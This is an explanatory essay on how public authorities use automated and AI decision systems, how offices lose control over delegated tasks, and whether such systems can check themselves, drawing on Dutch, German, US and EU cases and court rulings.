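# Governing AI in public administration: state and non-state roles, and the limits of self-control

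## How public authorities use automated systems to decide

Public authorities have used computers to handle benefits, taxes and permits for decades. In some fields, software now makes the decision itself. A German tax office, for example, can issue an assessment that no official has read. In other fields, software produces a score or recommendation that an official uses to decide. Both kinds of software are called *automated decision systems*. Some follow rules written by programmers, others use machine learning, and a few newer ones use language models like those behind ChatGPT. The state runs these systems, usually with private suppliers, and must also keep them within the law.

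### Administrative decisions and discretion

An administrative decision is a legally binding decision by a public authority about an individual or private organisation, such as a benefit refusal or a tax assessment. The German legal equivalent is the administrative act (Djeffal 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*). A speed limit on an electronic road sign is also an administrative act in Germany, and a traffic control system can set one from weather and traffic data with no official involved. Advice and planning are not administrative decisions because they are not binding. For example, a forecast of next year's benefit claims may change a budget, but it does not determine any claimant's benefits.

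Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes. In a hypothetical housing benefit claim, a tenant applies online, states her rent and income, and uploads a lease and some payslips. The authority checks her identity, compares her figures with tax records, tests the claim against the conditions in the law and calculates an amount, though the steps differ between countries. Little of this involves discretion. If the income limit is 2,000 a month and she earns 2,100, only one outcome is lawful, even if her income was hard to establish.

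Now suppose the tenant applied three weeks late because she was in hospital, and the authority *may* backdate late claims. The authority can lawfully pay her for those weeks or refuse, so an official has to choose and be able to justify the choice. The authority then sends her its decision with reasons. If she disagrees, she can ask the authority to reconsider, and then appeal to a tribunal or court, which examines whether the authority applied the law correctly and stayed within the limits of its discretion.

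Public authorities can use software at any of these points. In the World Economic Forum article *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen (2026) imagines a citizen filing a housing claim at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed and approved it without any employee logging in. If the claim were refused instead, the citizen would need reasons she could understand and a person with the power to reconsider.

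Automation also moves discretion from caseworkers, who decided for one tenant at a time, to software teams, who decide once for every tenant. Programmers who automate the backdating rule must decide in advance which excuses count, or have the program hand the case to a person. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, use an older name for this change, the shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy.

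### Four kinds of system

How the software works strongly affects what an official can check and what a claimant can dispute. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems into five classes on this basis. Two of these cover predictive scoring and differ in whether an expert can read what the model has learned, so for most purposes they can be treated as one, leaving four.

In rule-based software, people write every rule. Examples include Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which these US states used to determine eligibility for public benefits. Scholars disagree on whether such software counts as AI. Its failures mostly came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly, or that distorted the policy they were meant to carry out. A correctly coded rule can also do harm when applied to real records. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a rule rejecting anyone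 with more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave.

Predictive scoring derives its rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each variable a weight, fitted to the county's historical child-welfare records. An auditor can read the weights to see what raises a score. A large neural network can't be read this way, so the auditor has to run test cases and study the results. Both kinds of model reproduce the patterns in the old records, including patterns that are no longer lawful.

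A generative model produces text or other content in response to a prompt. Usually a private company has trained it on general material, and the authority adapts it to a local task. New York City offered its MyCity chatbot to business owners as a guide to local rules, but it generated advice to break the law, including that employers may take a cut of their workers' tips. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the city had not tested the chatbot enough on local rules. They add that a generative model, unlike rule-based software, can give a fluent explanation of its output that may not match how it produced that output.

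An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal with little human direction. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 post by officials from several governments. Estonia's Bürokratt is an early government example, though it is still more a plan than a finished product. It began as a rule-based chatbot. Its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases by itself, and they eventually want Bürokratt to coordinate the AI agents of different agencies.

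The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) lists continuous learning among the features of agentic AI. Rystrøm and colleagues do not require it, and it is better to treat agency and continuous learning as separate properties. A self-learning system changes its own decision criteria from data after an authority has put it to use. An AI agent may take forty steps without approval while its criteria stay fixed, and a scoring model that takes no steps may still be self-learning.

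Research often blurs these kinds of system together. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. A finding about Allegheny's score may not hold for MyCity.

### Recommending and deciding

Any of the four kinds can either recommend or decide. A system decides when its output takes legal effect without an official adopting it, and recommends when an official must still adopt the output and may refuse. Germany's automatic tax assessments, which the Tax Code has permitted since a reform of taxation procedure, are decisions. According to Djeffal, the legislature reasoned that tax offices had so many cases that the quality and uniformity of their decisions suffered, and that automation would free staff for the difficult cases. The Allegheny score is a recommendation at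 most, since staff still decide what to do about the family.

Many real arrangements fall in between. Tax authorities use risk models to select who must send in receipts. Selection is not yet an administrative decision, but it determines who faces scrutiny. Australia's "online compliance intervention", which became notorious as Robodebt, matched income data and sent letters to people whose records disagreed. Those who did not object received a payment notice. The recipient's silence replaced an official's approval, and Djeffal notes that the people worst hit included those least able to defend themselves. Proceedings against citizens rose up to fiftyfold.

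Safeguards often depend on where a government draws the line between systems that decide and systems that only recommend. In 2024 US federal agencies had to flag AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. In 2025 the test became whether the output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared entries that appeared in both years. Of the flagged uses, 175 kept their status and 32 were downgraded, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. A use could be downgraded on that ground without any change to the software. An official who nearly always follows a score can truthfully call it one factor among several, so the wording of a rule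 cannot establish whether a system only recommends. That depends on how often officials depart from the system's output, and whether they have the time and information to do so.

### How far governments have got

The broadest official count comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, with 86% using it for internal processes, 75% for public services and 36% for policymaking. Generative AI was in use in 64% of the countries, mainly for drafting, searching and summarising. Only ten of the 36 reported any measurement of what their AI uses had achieved. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they miss most of the recent work on AI agents. A country with one chatbot on one ministry's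 website counts as a user, and the figures don't show how many decisions about people involve AI.

The United States publishes an inventory of individual government uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses, an increase of 105% on 2024, whereas Brookings gives an increase of 69%. The higher figure is based on 1,757 uses in 2024, while the lower one implies about 2,130. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the cause of the rise was "probably both" better reporting and real growth "and also NASA", whose list had grown sharply.

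About half of the entries are past the planning stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted. Generative AI has grown fastest. According to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Agencies report these figures themselves, and some offices are unsure what to report.

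The figures for AI agents are weaker. The World Economic Forum, working with the consultancy Capgemini, placed half of 70 government functions in its high or medium readiness areas for agentic AI. Medium readiness means phased introduction after further preparation, but PYMNTS, a news site on payments and commerce, reported that half of the functions are ready now. The ratings also concern types of task, such as document validation, and do not measure how well prepared any particular government is. PYMNTS also reported that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots of AI agents.

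The second claim comes from Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a survey that the software company ServiceNow sponsored and that closes by recommending a single oversight platform, the kind of product ServiceNow sells. Among respondents, 53% were exploring AI agents or planning pilots, 22% were running a pilot, and 15% had fully or partly implemented AI agents. The respondents were a little over 200 technology executives, according to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026), so these percentages are shares of executives, not of agencies. For high-risk data such as benefit claims, 78% said their agency requires formal human approval before an AI system takes a high-risk action. The survey shows wide interest in AI agents, but neither publication reports how many decisions about people the agents have made.

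### The state as user, promoter and regulator

Djeffal describes three ways governments relate to this technology. They use it, and they promote it through research funding, infrastructure and their criteria for awarding contracts. They also regulate it to protect individual rights and the public interest. The state thus sets rules for software and also uses software to apply its rules to people.

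These roles conflict because each has its own measure of success. An authority that uses a system wants it to clear the backlog, and every required test delays that. A ministry that promotes AI can show success by the number of projects it has started. A regulator must be willing to stop a project, even one on which the government has staked its reputation. Legal rules can also either favour or restrict automation. Djeffal argues that the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a decision within a reasonable time, could oblige authorities to adopt algorithms when these are much faster and better. German law, however, forbids purely automatic decisions about civil servants where personal data are involved.

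The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, holds all of these roles. Its memoranda encourage agencies to adopt AI faster and set the safeguards for high-impact uses, and it collects the inventory that outsiders can use to check on both. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that the office requires. One would expect such gaps from an overseer with a stake in adoption, but scarce technical staff and uncertainty about what to report would leave similar ones. Either explanation could also account for the OECD's findings. All 36 countries in its survey have some kind of guardrail for AI in government, but only 14 require a risk assessment before a system goes live and only 11 audit systems afterwards. Most duties under the EU's AI Act did not yet apply in the years the survey covers, so these numbers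 may rise.

Holding several roles also has an advantage, because a government that runs such systems learns what safeguards cost and which checks catch errors, and can then write better rules. It is harder to ensure that the people who check the systems are independent of the people who build them. Spain has a separate agency, AESIA, to supervise AI in public and private bodies, but the agency is still part of the state it supervises.

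The state is therefore made up of separate bodies that may want different things. A state actor is a body that exercises public authority, such as a parliament, a ministry, a city, a regulator or a court. A non-state actor is a company, standards body, auditor, campaign group, news outlet or research body that takes part in governance. Only state bodies can make hard law, which *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development* (Sigfrids, Nieminen and colleagues, 2022) describes as formal rules that pass through a legislative process and carry sanctions. Soft law covers codes of conduct, recommendations and technical standards, and non-state actors write much of it.

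In many public offices, state and non-state actors both shape automated decisions. Contractors helped develop 72% of the US uses in full operation whose developer is on record. When such a system wrongly refuses a tenant housing benefit, the caseworker may not know why, and the contractor who does know owes her no explanation. This raises the questions of who in the office could have stopped the refusal, and whether an official who sees only a score controls the decision by approving it. If an authority is a poor judge of the systems it depends on, it also matters which outside body can check them and who gives that body the power to do so.

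## Why an office loses control when a machine acts for it

An office controls a task it has handed over if it can judge the work, correct it and take the task back. Software can weaken all three abilities while the office keeps full legal authority over the result. How this happens depends on whether the software is automated, autonomous or self-learning, and these properties are easy to confuse.

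### Automation, autonomy and self-learning

Automation means software does work a person used to do. Autonomy is how many steps a system takes without human approval, and how freely it chooses them. A system can have either property without being self-learning.

Dutch income tax is heavily automated. Employers and benefit agencies send their figures to the tax authority, which fills in the return in advance. The taxpayer checks and digitally signs it, and a program calculates what she owes. According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns submitted each year, and fixed fraud-risk rules send the rest to an official. The program takes many steps without approval, but it has little autonomy because programmers specified every step. The same return will always produce the same assessment until somebody edits the rules.

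A fraud score may have even less autonomy and still be harder to predict. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that only rates each claim from 1 to 100, and an official decides which claims to investigate. If the office feeds the result of every investigation back into the model, a claim that scored 40 in March may score 70 in June, although nothing in the claimant's file has changed.

Suppose the office tells an AI agent to close dormant claims. The agent looks up a claimant's records, writes to her, reads her answer, perhaps asks for another document, and closes the case. The office set the goal, but the agent chose the steps, and it may request a document from one claimant but not from another in the same position.

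Each system needs a different kind of check. In principle, the office can check the tax program once, and again whenever someone edits it. A self-learning score needs a new check each time it changes, which may be every night. The AI agent has no complete list of rules that would show what it will do with a given claim, so the office has to examine what it did, in every case or in a sample.

### Handing a task to a delegate

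Social scientists study delegation as the principal–agent problem. A principal hands a task to someone who acts on its behalf, as a ministry does with a tax office. Economists call the second party the "agent", but "delegate" avoids confusion with AI agents. The delegate usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. The principal can supervise, but supervision takes time and skill, and a principal who checks everything gains little by delegating.

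Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply this theory to software and argue that all six assumptions of the standard model are relevant to AI. Some fit easily. For example, an AI system's output affects whether a policy succeeds, and the office sees the results but not the work behind them. The assumption that delegates are self-interested and may shirk fits less well, because software has no interests. Wuttke and colleagues replace shirking with error, since biased training data or a badly specified objective can make a system's output differ from what the office wanted.

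Principals usually manage self-interested delegates through incentives, such as bonuses or the threat of dismissal. Incentives have no effect on a fraud-scoring system itself. They can still influence the people who build and run it, but only after someone has noticed that the output is wrong and found out why.

The standard model also assumes that the principal has the stronger bargaining position and can dictate terms. That may be true when an office adopts a system, but as Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge, outside suppliers, standard products and the loss of skilled staff then reduce the office's power to renegotiate or withdraw. Political scientists call the general pattern the competence–control dilemma. A principal wants a capable delegate, but one far more capable than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule.

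Wuttke and colleagues derive three tensions from the theory, which correspond closely to the three abilities an office needs. *Assessability* is whether anyone can evaluate how the system reaches its decisions. *Dependency* means that the office can no longer withdraw the task. *Contestability* is whether anyone can challenge a decision and have it corrected. They apply contestability both to citizens who appeal and to authorities that want to overrule their own system. One can exist without the other, since a citizen may win her appeal while the office keeps making the same mistake with everyone else.

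### Opacity, volume and lost expertise

Opacity makes a machine's work hard to assess, and systems much simpler than large neural networks, the usual example, can be opaque. The Dutch systems for income tax and child benefit only apply fixed calculations to data, yet Zouridis and colleagues report that their decision rules were "virtually untraceable". Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process, because programmers had been adding to old software for years and had built some of the rules into the forms that citizens fill in. This ruled out the only check that was possible in principle.

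Opacity can also be a legal choice. US courts, for example, generally do not review an agency's decision about whom to pursue for breaking the law. Courts may therefore never examine a model that picks enforcement targets, even if its workings are easy to understand. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, argues that much of what looks like technical opacity in government comes from such legal choices.

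Volume makes mistakes hard to correct. If Dutch officials spent one minute on each of the 9.9 million returns that the computer decides, they would need 165,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a hundred people. Reviewers would see only a small part of the output, and they probably wouldn't catch every error in it. The software's fraud-risk rules select the returns that reach an official, and the authority relies on taxpayers to notice mistakes in the rest.

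An unnoticed mistake can spread. The Dutch tax assessment also fixes a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. Someone with too high an income on record could lose a supplement and never connect the loss with her tax return. Zouridis and colleagues found that the systems had trouble applying later corrections to past decisions. Where a decision existed as a short code, staff could not delete it, only attach a note that it was wrong.

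An office that loses the expertise to do a task will find it hard to take the task back from a machine. Until 1990, Dutch police officers, prosecutors and judges each used their own judgement on a speeding case. An officer might let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor might reduce the fine because a road sign was missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence and a central collection agency sent out a fixed fine. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the agency's employees as entering data, checking addresses and handling payments that the computer could not process. None of this work required legal judgement, so the agency had nobody who could have decided cases the old way. An office that buys its system from a private supplier may never have had the relevant expertise.

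An office that keeps its staff can still change course. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) cites a public body that tried out an AI tool for housing benefit applications. The body ended the project because the law changed too often for the tool to estimate applicants' income in advance. The tool only supported the staff who made the decisions, so they could presumably carry on without it.

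Lost expertise is the hardest of these problems to foresee because it first appears in the accounts as a saving. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success". The system works well enough that the office gives it more cases and cuts the staff who used to handle them. When the system goes wrong, the people who could have spotted the fault or replaced the system have left.

### An experiment on the sense of control

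Wuttke and colleagues also tested how people react when they learn about these tensions. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a paid online panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions of imagined public services, covering tax returns, welfare applications and the risk of releasing a defendant on bail.

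For each service, participants read one of five versions, assigned at random. One described human officials who worked slowly and made occasional mistakes. A second described an AI system that did the work faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the second text and added a paragraph about one of the tensions. In the tax scenario, the dependency paragraph described an authority that had laid off auditors and could not find the cause of errors in the returns of self-employed people. The assessability paragraph described a manufacturer that refused to disclose the system's rules and data. In the contestability paragraph, the AI system itself carried out the first review of objections.

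Participants who read about the faster AI system trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, with average trust of 3.71 against 3.21. But they also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, although the text mentioned no drawback. The effect was much larger when the text added a paragraph on dependency, contestability or assessability. The feeling of losing control averaged 4.14 among readers of the human version, but 5.43 among those who read about dependency, 5.36 for contestability and 5.43 for assessability. These three groups also trusted the government less than readers of the human version did, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of each group wanted the state to use less AI.

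The experiment measured feelings about control, but an office can lose control without anyone feeling it. The questions were also broad, such as whether decisions affecting participants' lives "are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The paragraphs about risk used strong language. The one on contestability ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" and also mentioned staff cuts, which belong under dependency. This overlap may help explain why three different defects had almost the same effect. No version described a human office with the same faults, such as officials who refuse to give reasons, so the experiment cannot separate reactions to AI from reactions to bad administration. The result for the faster AI system is more informative, because the feeling of control fell even though the text was wholly favourable.

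### From caseworkers to system designers

The Dutch student grant office is an example of what happens to officials' freedom to decide when software takes over. Officials there once judged each applicant individually. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave some women less on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. In one case the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

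Computers entered this office in the 1960s to store data and print decisions. According to Bovens and Zouridis, each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it, so the rules became more detailed and left officers less to judge. By the early 1980s, an officer did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well. Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a change from a street-level bureaucracy to a screen-level one, and then to a system-level one.

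They argue that discretion moved to the people who designed the system, who had to decide, for example, how to define a vague term or which databases to link. In the student finance system, designers built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

The legal checks on caseworkers do not suit software designers well. Superiors signed caseworkers' decisions, lawyers reviewed some of them in advance, and citizens could object and then go to court. These checks all apply to one decision at a time. A designer's choice settles how the office will treat everyone in the same situation, which makes it more like legislation, but no parliament votes on it. Bovens and Zouridis therefore proposed that parliament should be able to check how agencies turn law into software, and that agencies should publish their decision trees. They also wanted hardship clauses,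 which let an official depart from the program when its result is plainly unjust.

Their argument covers large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and they left open whether it extends to work such as teaching or nursing. Later research suggests that even in such agencies, front-line staff keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues discuss a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in two Dutch organisations kept room for interpretation, but that it had become hidden as reports and management data replaced conversations between caseworkers, lawyers and managers. If this is common, managers can lose sight of choices made by both the designers and their own front-line staff.

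Formal authority still rests with ministers and senior managers, who must approve each new application or link between databases. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposes improvements, and management decides which to adopt. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the developers nevertheless steer much of the software's development. This is the competence–control dilemma inside a single organisation, since managers can refuse a proposal but depend on the developers to explain it.

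AI agents may move discretion again. If an AI agent judges whether a claimant's excuse for a late application is good enough, something like a caseworker's discretion returns to the individual case, but no caseworker exercises it, and no designer has settled the answer in advance. German law would not allow this decision to be fully automated. According to Mitrou and colleagues, it permits full automation only where there is a legal basis and no discretion, either in interpreting the conditions or in choosing the outcome. The travel-expenses case suggests that this rule is hard to apply strictly, because a provision may seem to leave no choice until someone has to program it.

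### Are human officials easier to control?

Principal–agent theory was applied to people long before it was applied to software, and public officials provide many examples of the problem it describes. Engstrom notes that some adjudicators at the US Social Security Administration grant disability benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. Unless their caseloads differ enormously, the outcome depends heavily on who reads the file, despite supervision and rights of appeal. Software may even improve matters. The same agency built a tool called Insight that analyses draft decisions for errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too much.

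Simple software has also caused some of the worst failures. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. It was a set of if-then rules. Engstrom points out that an office could print this kind of logic on paper and follow it without programming experience. He worries less about the opacity of advanced AI than about small public bodies that have too little money or technical skill to oversee the tools they build or buy.

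The objection is sound against anyone who compares software with an ideal office of well-supervised staff. But control over software still fails differently, because a wrong line in a program harms everyone it applies to, while an adjudicator who refuses too many claims harms the people whose files she handles. This also makes software easier to repair, since one correction can fix every later case.

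However, errors in software can be harder to detect. The spread between 10% and 90% was visible because the agency had many adjudicators to compare. A single program that wrongly refuses every claim of a certain type produces no such spread, so the office will find the mistake only if it runs test cases or listens to complaints. Software can also be harder to replace. An office can pass a bad adjudicator's files to a colleague, but if it switches off its only program, it needs staff it may no longer employ.

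### Could AI make administration easier to scrutinise?

Some legal scholars argue that AI could make government easier to understand. Engstrom observes that automation can bring transparency that paper systems lacked. For example, a tax authority that builds a model to choose whom to audit can state how much efficiency it is giving up for fairness, whereas an investigator working from hunches makes the same trade-off without writing it down.

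*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) develops the idea into a proposal for US law. Government needs expertise to deal with new technology, but the more expert it becomes, the harder its work is for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Caputo calls this the capability–accountability trap. The law has responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure, and these demands have become a burden themselves. For example, the recent revision of the US limit for fine particle pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

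The quality at stake is *scrutability*, which means how easily the people who must oversee, contest or take part in government action can understand it, including the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. Caputo treats it as a precondition for accountability, since nobody can question or punish conduct they cannot understand or attribute. Caputo reads recent Supreme Court rulings as attempts to increase scrutability by moving power from expert agencies to the courts, Congress and the President, which sacrifices the agencies' expertise. AI might instead make government action easier to understand. Agencies could use it to process claims and comments, and their overseers could use it to search a large record, put technical passages into plain language and find the assumptions behind a conclusion.

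The proposal would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system used in an official action, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would define when an update alters the rule the system applies, and the agency would then have to follow a formal procedure as if it were amending the rule. Courts would stop deferring to an agency's expertise as such and would instead check whether it had audited its AI tools against set standards. Caputo also calls for testing in each field of use, and concedes that agencies and courts may not carry out the scheme well.

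No agency or court has yet shown that such a scheme works, and much depends on whether overseers could trust what the AI tells them. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a generative model's fluent explanation may not match how it produced its output, and overseers face the same problem. A judge who relies on a wrong summary of a long record may be worse off than one who knows she has not read it. The change trigger suits a fixed-rule program, which changes when somebody edits it. A self-learning score may change every night by amounts too small to set off the trigger, and these changes may add up to a different rule within a year. The trigger would catch this only if it measured the total change since the last approval.

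Scrutability also helps most with the first ability an office needs, which is to judge the work. It helps somewhat with correction, because an overseer who understands an error can order the office to fix it. It does little for an office that no longer has the staff to do the work itself. A court with a complete and accurate account of a tax program could order the authority to stop using it, but the authority would still need people who know how to assess a tax return.

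## Whether an automated administration can control itself

Outside supervision is expensive, so it would help if the system, or the office that runs it, could do the checking. *Self-control* here means that the party being controlled also does the controlling. The term covers three arrangements, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

### Three meanings of self-control

A machine can limit or correct itself. Djeffal describes cameras that look for free parking spaces and blur faces and number plates in real time, so that nobody can identify the drivers. A benefits program that blocks any payment above the legal maximum also limits itself. A language model that checks its draft letter for mistakes before sending it tries to correct itself.

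An authority can check its own systems, for example by having internal auditors redo a sample of decisions or a data protection officer on its staff read the logs. These people can look at documents the software never received, but they usually depend on the same management as the team that runs it.

An industry can regulate its members, for example through a code of conduct that software suppliers write and promise to follow. Such self-regulation concerns how companies and the state share the work of governing and has little bearing on whether a public office can trust its own checks.

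Software sometimes controls officials. According to Djeffal, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security may normally examine federal data traffic only automatically, and its staff may look at the data once the software has found signs of malware or a security gap. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, imagines software that reads officials' decisions and alerts the office or the citizen when one departs from the law or from earlier practice. The citizen might then get an automatic appeal, or the official might have to give fuller reasons. This is closer to an outside check, but software that learned "earlier practice" from the office's own files would treat a long-standing mistake as normal and might flag the one official who applied the law correctly.

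### Why a check needs some independence

The case against relying on a machine or an authority to check itself has four premises.

A check on an automated decision needs information from a source the decision did not use. If a benefits program refuses a woman a supplement because of a wrong entry in a national income database, comparing the refusal with the same database will not reveal the mistake. Her payslips would reveal it, but the program does not use them.

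A check also needs its own standard. An office that judges its software by the number of cases closed will rate a program highly for refusing claims quickly, even if the program refuses people who are legally entitled to the benefit.

Whoever carries out a check needs power over what they are checking. An auditor with the information and standard needed to find a fault may still change nothing if they can only report it to the manager who commissioned the software.

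The last premise is that a self-check may share the errors of the system it checks. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 500 claims a year. A reviewer with separate information who catches 80% of the errors leaves 100 uncorrected. Now suppose the system checks itself, and 300 of the wrong refusals come from a cause that also affects the check, such as a misreading of one type of lease. The self-check misses all 300 and catches 80% of the other 200, which leaves 340 uncorrected.

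If *E* is the number of errors, *s* the share the check misses because of a common cause, and *c* the catch rate for the rest, the check leaves *E* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)) errors. With 500 errors, 60% of them from a common cause, raising *c* to 100% would still leave 300. The office may not notice, because at a *c* of 80% the check would catch 80% of the simple mistakes the office planted as a test, but only 32% of real errors.

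If the premises hold, a self-check that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Self-checks can still be useful, because a program can test every case for missing pages or impossible dates at almost no cost, which no human team could do.

The premises also imply that many human checks are weak. An official who approves a refusal after reading only the program's summary has no information of her own, whereas a separate program with direct access to employers' records would have some. Complete independence would mean doing all the work twice, so an office has to decide where a shared error would do the most damage and put its separate checks there.

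### Self-learning systems and the EU's passenger data

Self-learning systems make the second premise especially hard to meet because their criteria change while the system is in use. Two European courts have dealt with this in policing cases.

The first case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which arose from a Belgian campaign group's challenge to its country's law on passenger data. An EU directive requires airlines to send the booking records of passengers on flights into and out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and pre-determined criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. When the computer reports a hit, a member of staff must review it individually before the unit passes it on. The police and other authorities may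 not rely on the automated result alone to take a decision that seriously affects someone.

The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such a system could make the individual review pointless, because staff might be unable to tell why the program had produced a hit. It could also deprive travellers of an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.

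This reasoning closely fits the independence argument. Fixed criteria let the reviewer, the supervisory authority and a judge all compare a hit with the same written standard. But if the system revises its criteria from its own results, any errors in those results also change the standard.

The judgment still leaves room for self-control by the authority. The unit has to review its criteria regularly, use what it has learned to reduce false positives, and document all its processing so that it can monitor itself. But the court surrounded these duties with outside checks:

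- The data protection officer must have access to the criteria and the databases.
- The national supervisory authority may audit both.
- Judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.
- Travellers need not learn the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work, so that they can decide whether to sue.

The court also noted that the supervisors need enough staff and equipment. Much still depends on the unit's reviewers, because the automated stage produces a fairly large number of false positives.

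Lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches. Some read it as excluding machine learning in practice. A 2023 commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that machine learning might still help to set the criteria under very strict conditions. The wording supports the second reading, since a model that staff have approved and frozen does not change itself without review. But the court's reasons go further than its wording, because a frozen neural network can be just as opaque to the person reviewing a hit.

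### The German judgment on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) examined laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link separate databases and search them together. Police in Hesse used this power thousands of times a year through the hessenDATA platform, while police in Hamburg had not yet used it. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and allowed Hesse to keep using a restricted version until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

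The laws set hardly any limits on methods, so their wording also covered self-learning systems. The court judged what the laws permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available. It reasoned that a self-learning system not only applies an officer's search profile but also refines it or creates a new one. Over time, such a system can depart from its human programming, and state oversight could become impossible.

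The court therefore allowed self-learning systems in police work only with special procedural safeguards. It also held that if a law permits police to use automated analysis before there is an "identifiable danger", the law itself must expressly exclude self-learning systems. An identifiable danger exists when specific facts point to a foreseeable harm and to particular people. The German court based these limits on how deeply a method intrudes on privacy and how strong the grounds for using it are, whereas the EU court had interpreted one word in one directive.

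The judgment also bears on authorities that check themselves. The police could not meet the requirements by limiting their platform to simple matching, because the limits had to be in the legislation. Hesse described a police practice that was narrower than its statute, but this did not save the statute, because the police can abandon a practice without asking parliament.

Evidence from the hearing suggests why the court was cautious. Police law required stored data to carry labels that help show what the police may use the data for. The participants agreed that nobody was attaching the labels in practice, and the police made broad use of the exemptions. Another rule let police reuse old case data only if the data offered a specific lead. Hesse's interior ministry held that one could never rule out that a piece of data might matter, and that anyone who appeared in a case file was "involved",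 which would include witnesses and people who report crimes. This interpretation suited what the ministry wanted to do, and under it the rule excluded almost nothing.

The court left some room for internal control. It suggested dividing oversight between independent data protection officers and officers within the authority, who could use random checks. Police would have to write down in each case why they were analysing certain data. Authorities would also have to publish their more detailed criteria, because people rarely know that the police have analysed their data and so seldom go to court. For complex matching, the law might have to provide for the state to monitor the software's performance over time. The court left the details open, and the judgment contains no evidence on how well such oversight works.

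Both judgments concern police powers, so they do not settle whether a benefits office may use a self-learning fraud score. A wrong score there may intrude less on privacy, but the official who reviews it still needs to know which criteria the system applied.

### How German tax offices check their own filters

German tax administration is an example of organisational self-control governed by statute. Tax offices must investigate the facts on their own initiative, including those that favour the taxpayer (research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, 2026). The reform that permitted automatic assessments took effect in January 2017 and made an exception to this duty (IBFD, a tax research organisation, 2022).

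The safeguards are in section 88(5) of the statute, available in English as the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*. The provision lets tax offices use a *risk management system*, which is software that decides which returns need a closer look, as long as the system meets certain minimum conditions. When a return arrives, the process works as follows:

1. The software applies its risk rules. If nothing stands out, the office can issue the assessment automatically.
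2. If the software flags the return, an official has to examine it.
3. Whatever the risk rules show, the office selects a sufficient number of returns at random for full examination by officials.
4. Officials can also pick out returns themselves.
5. The authority regularly tests whether the system is achieving its aims.

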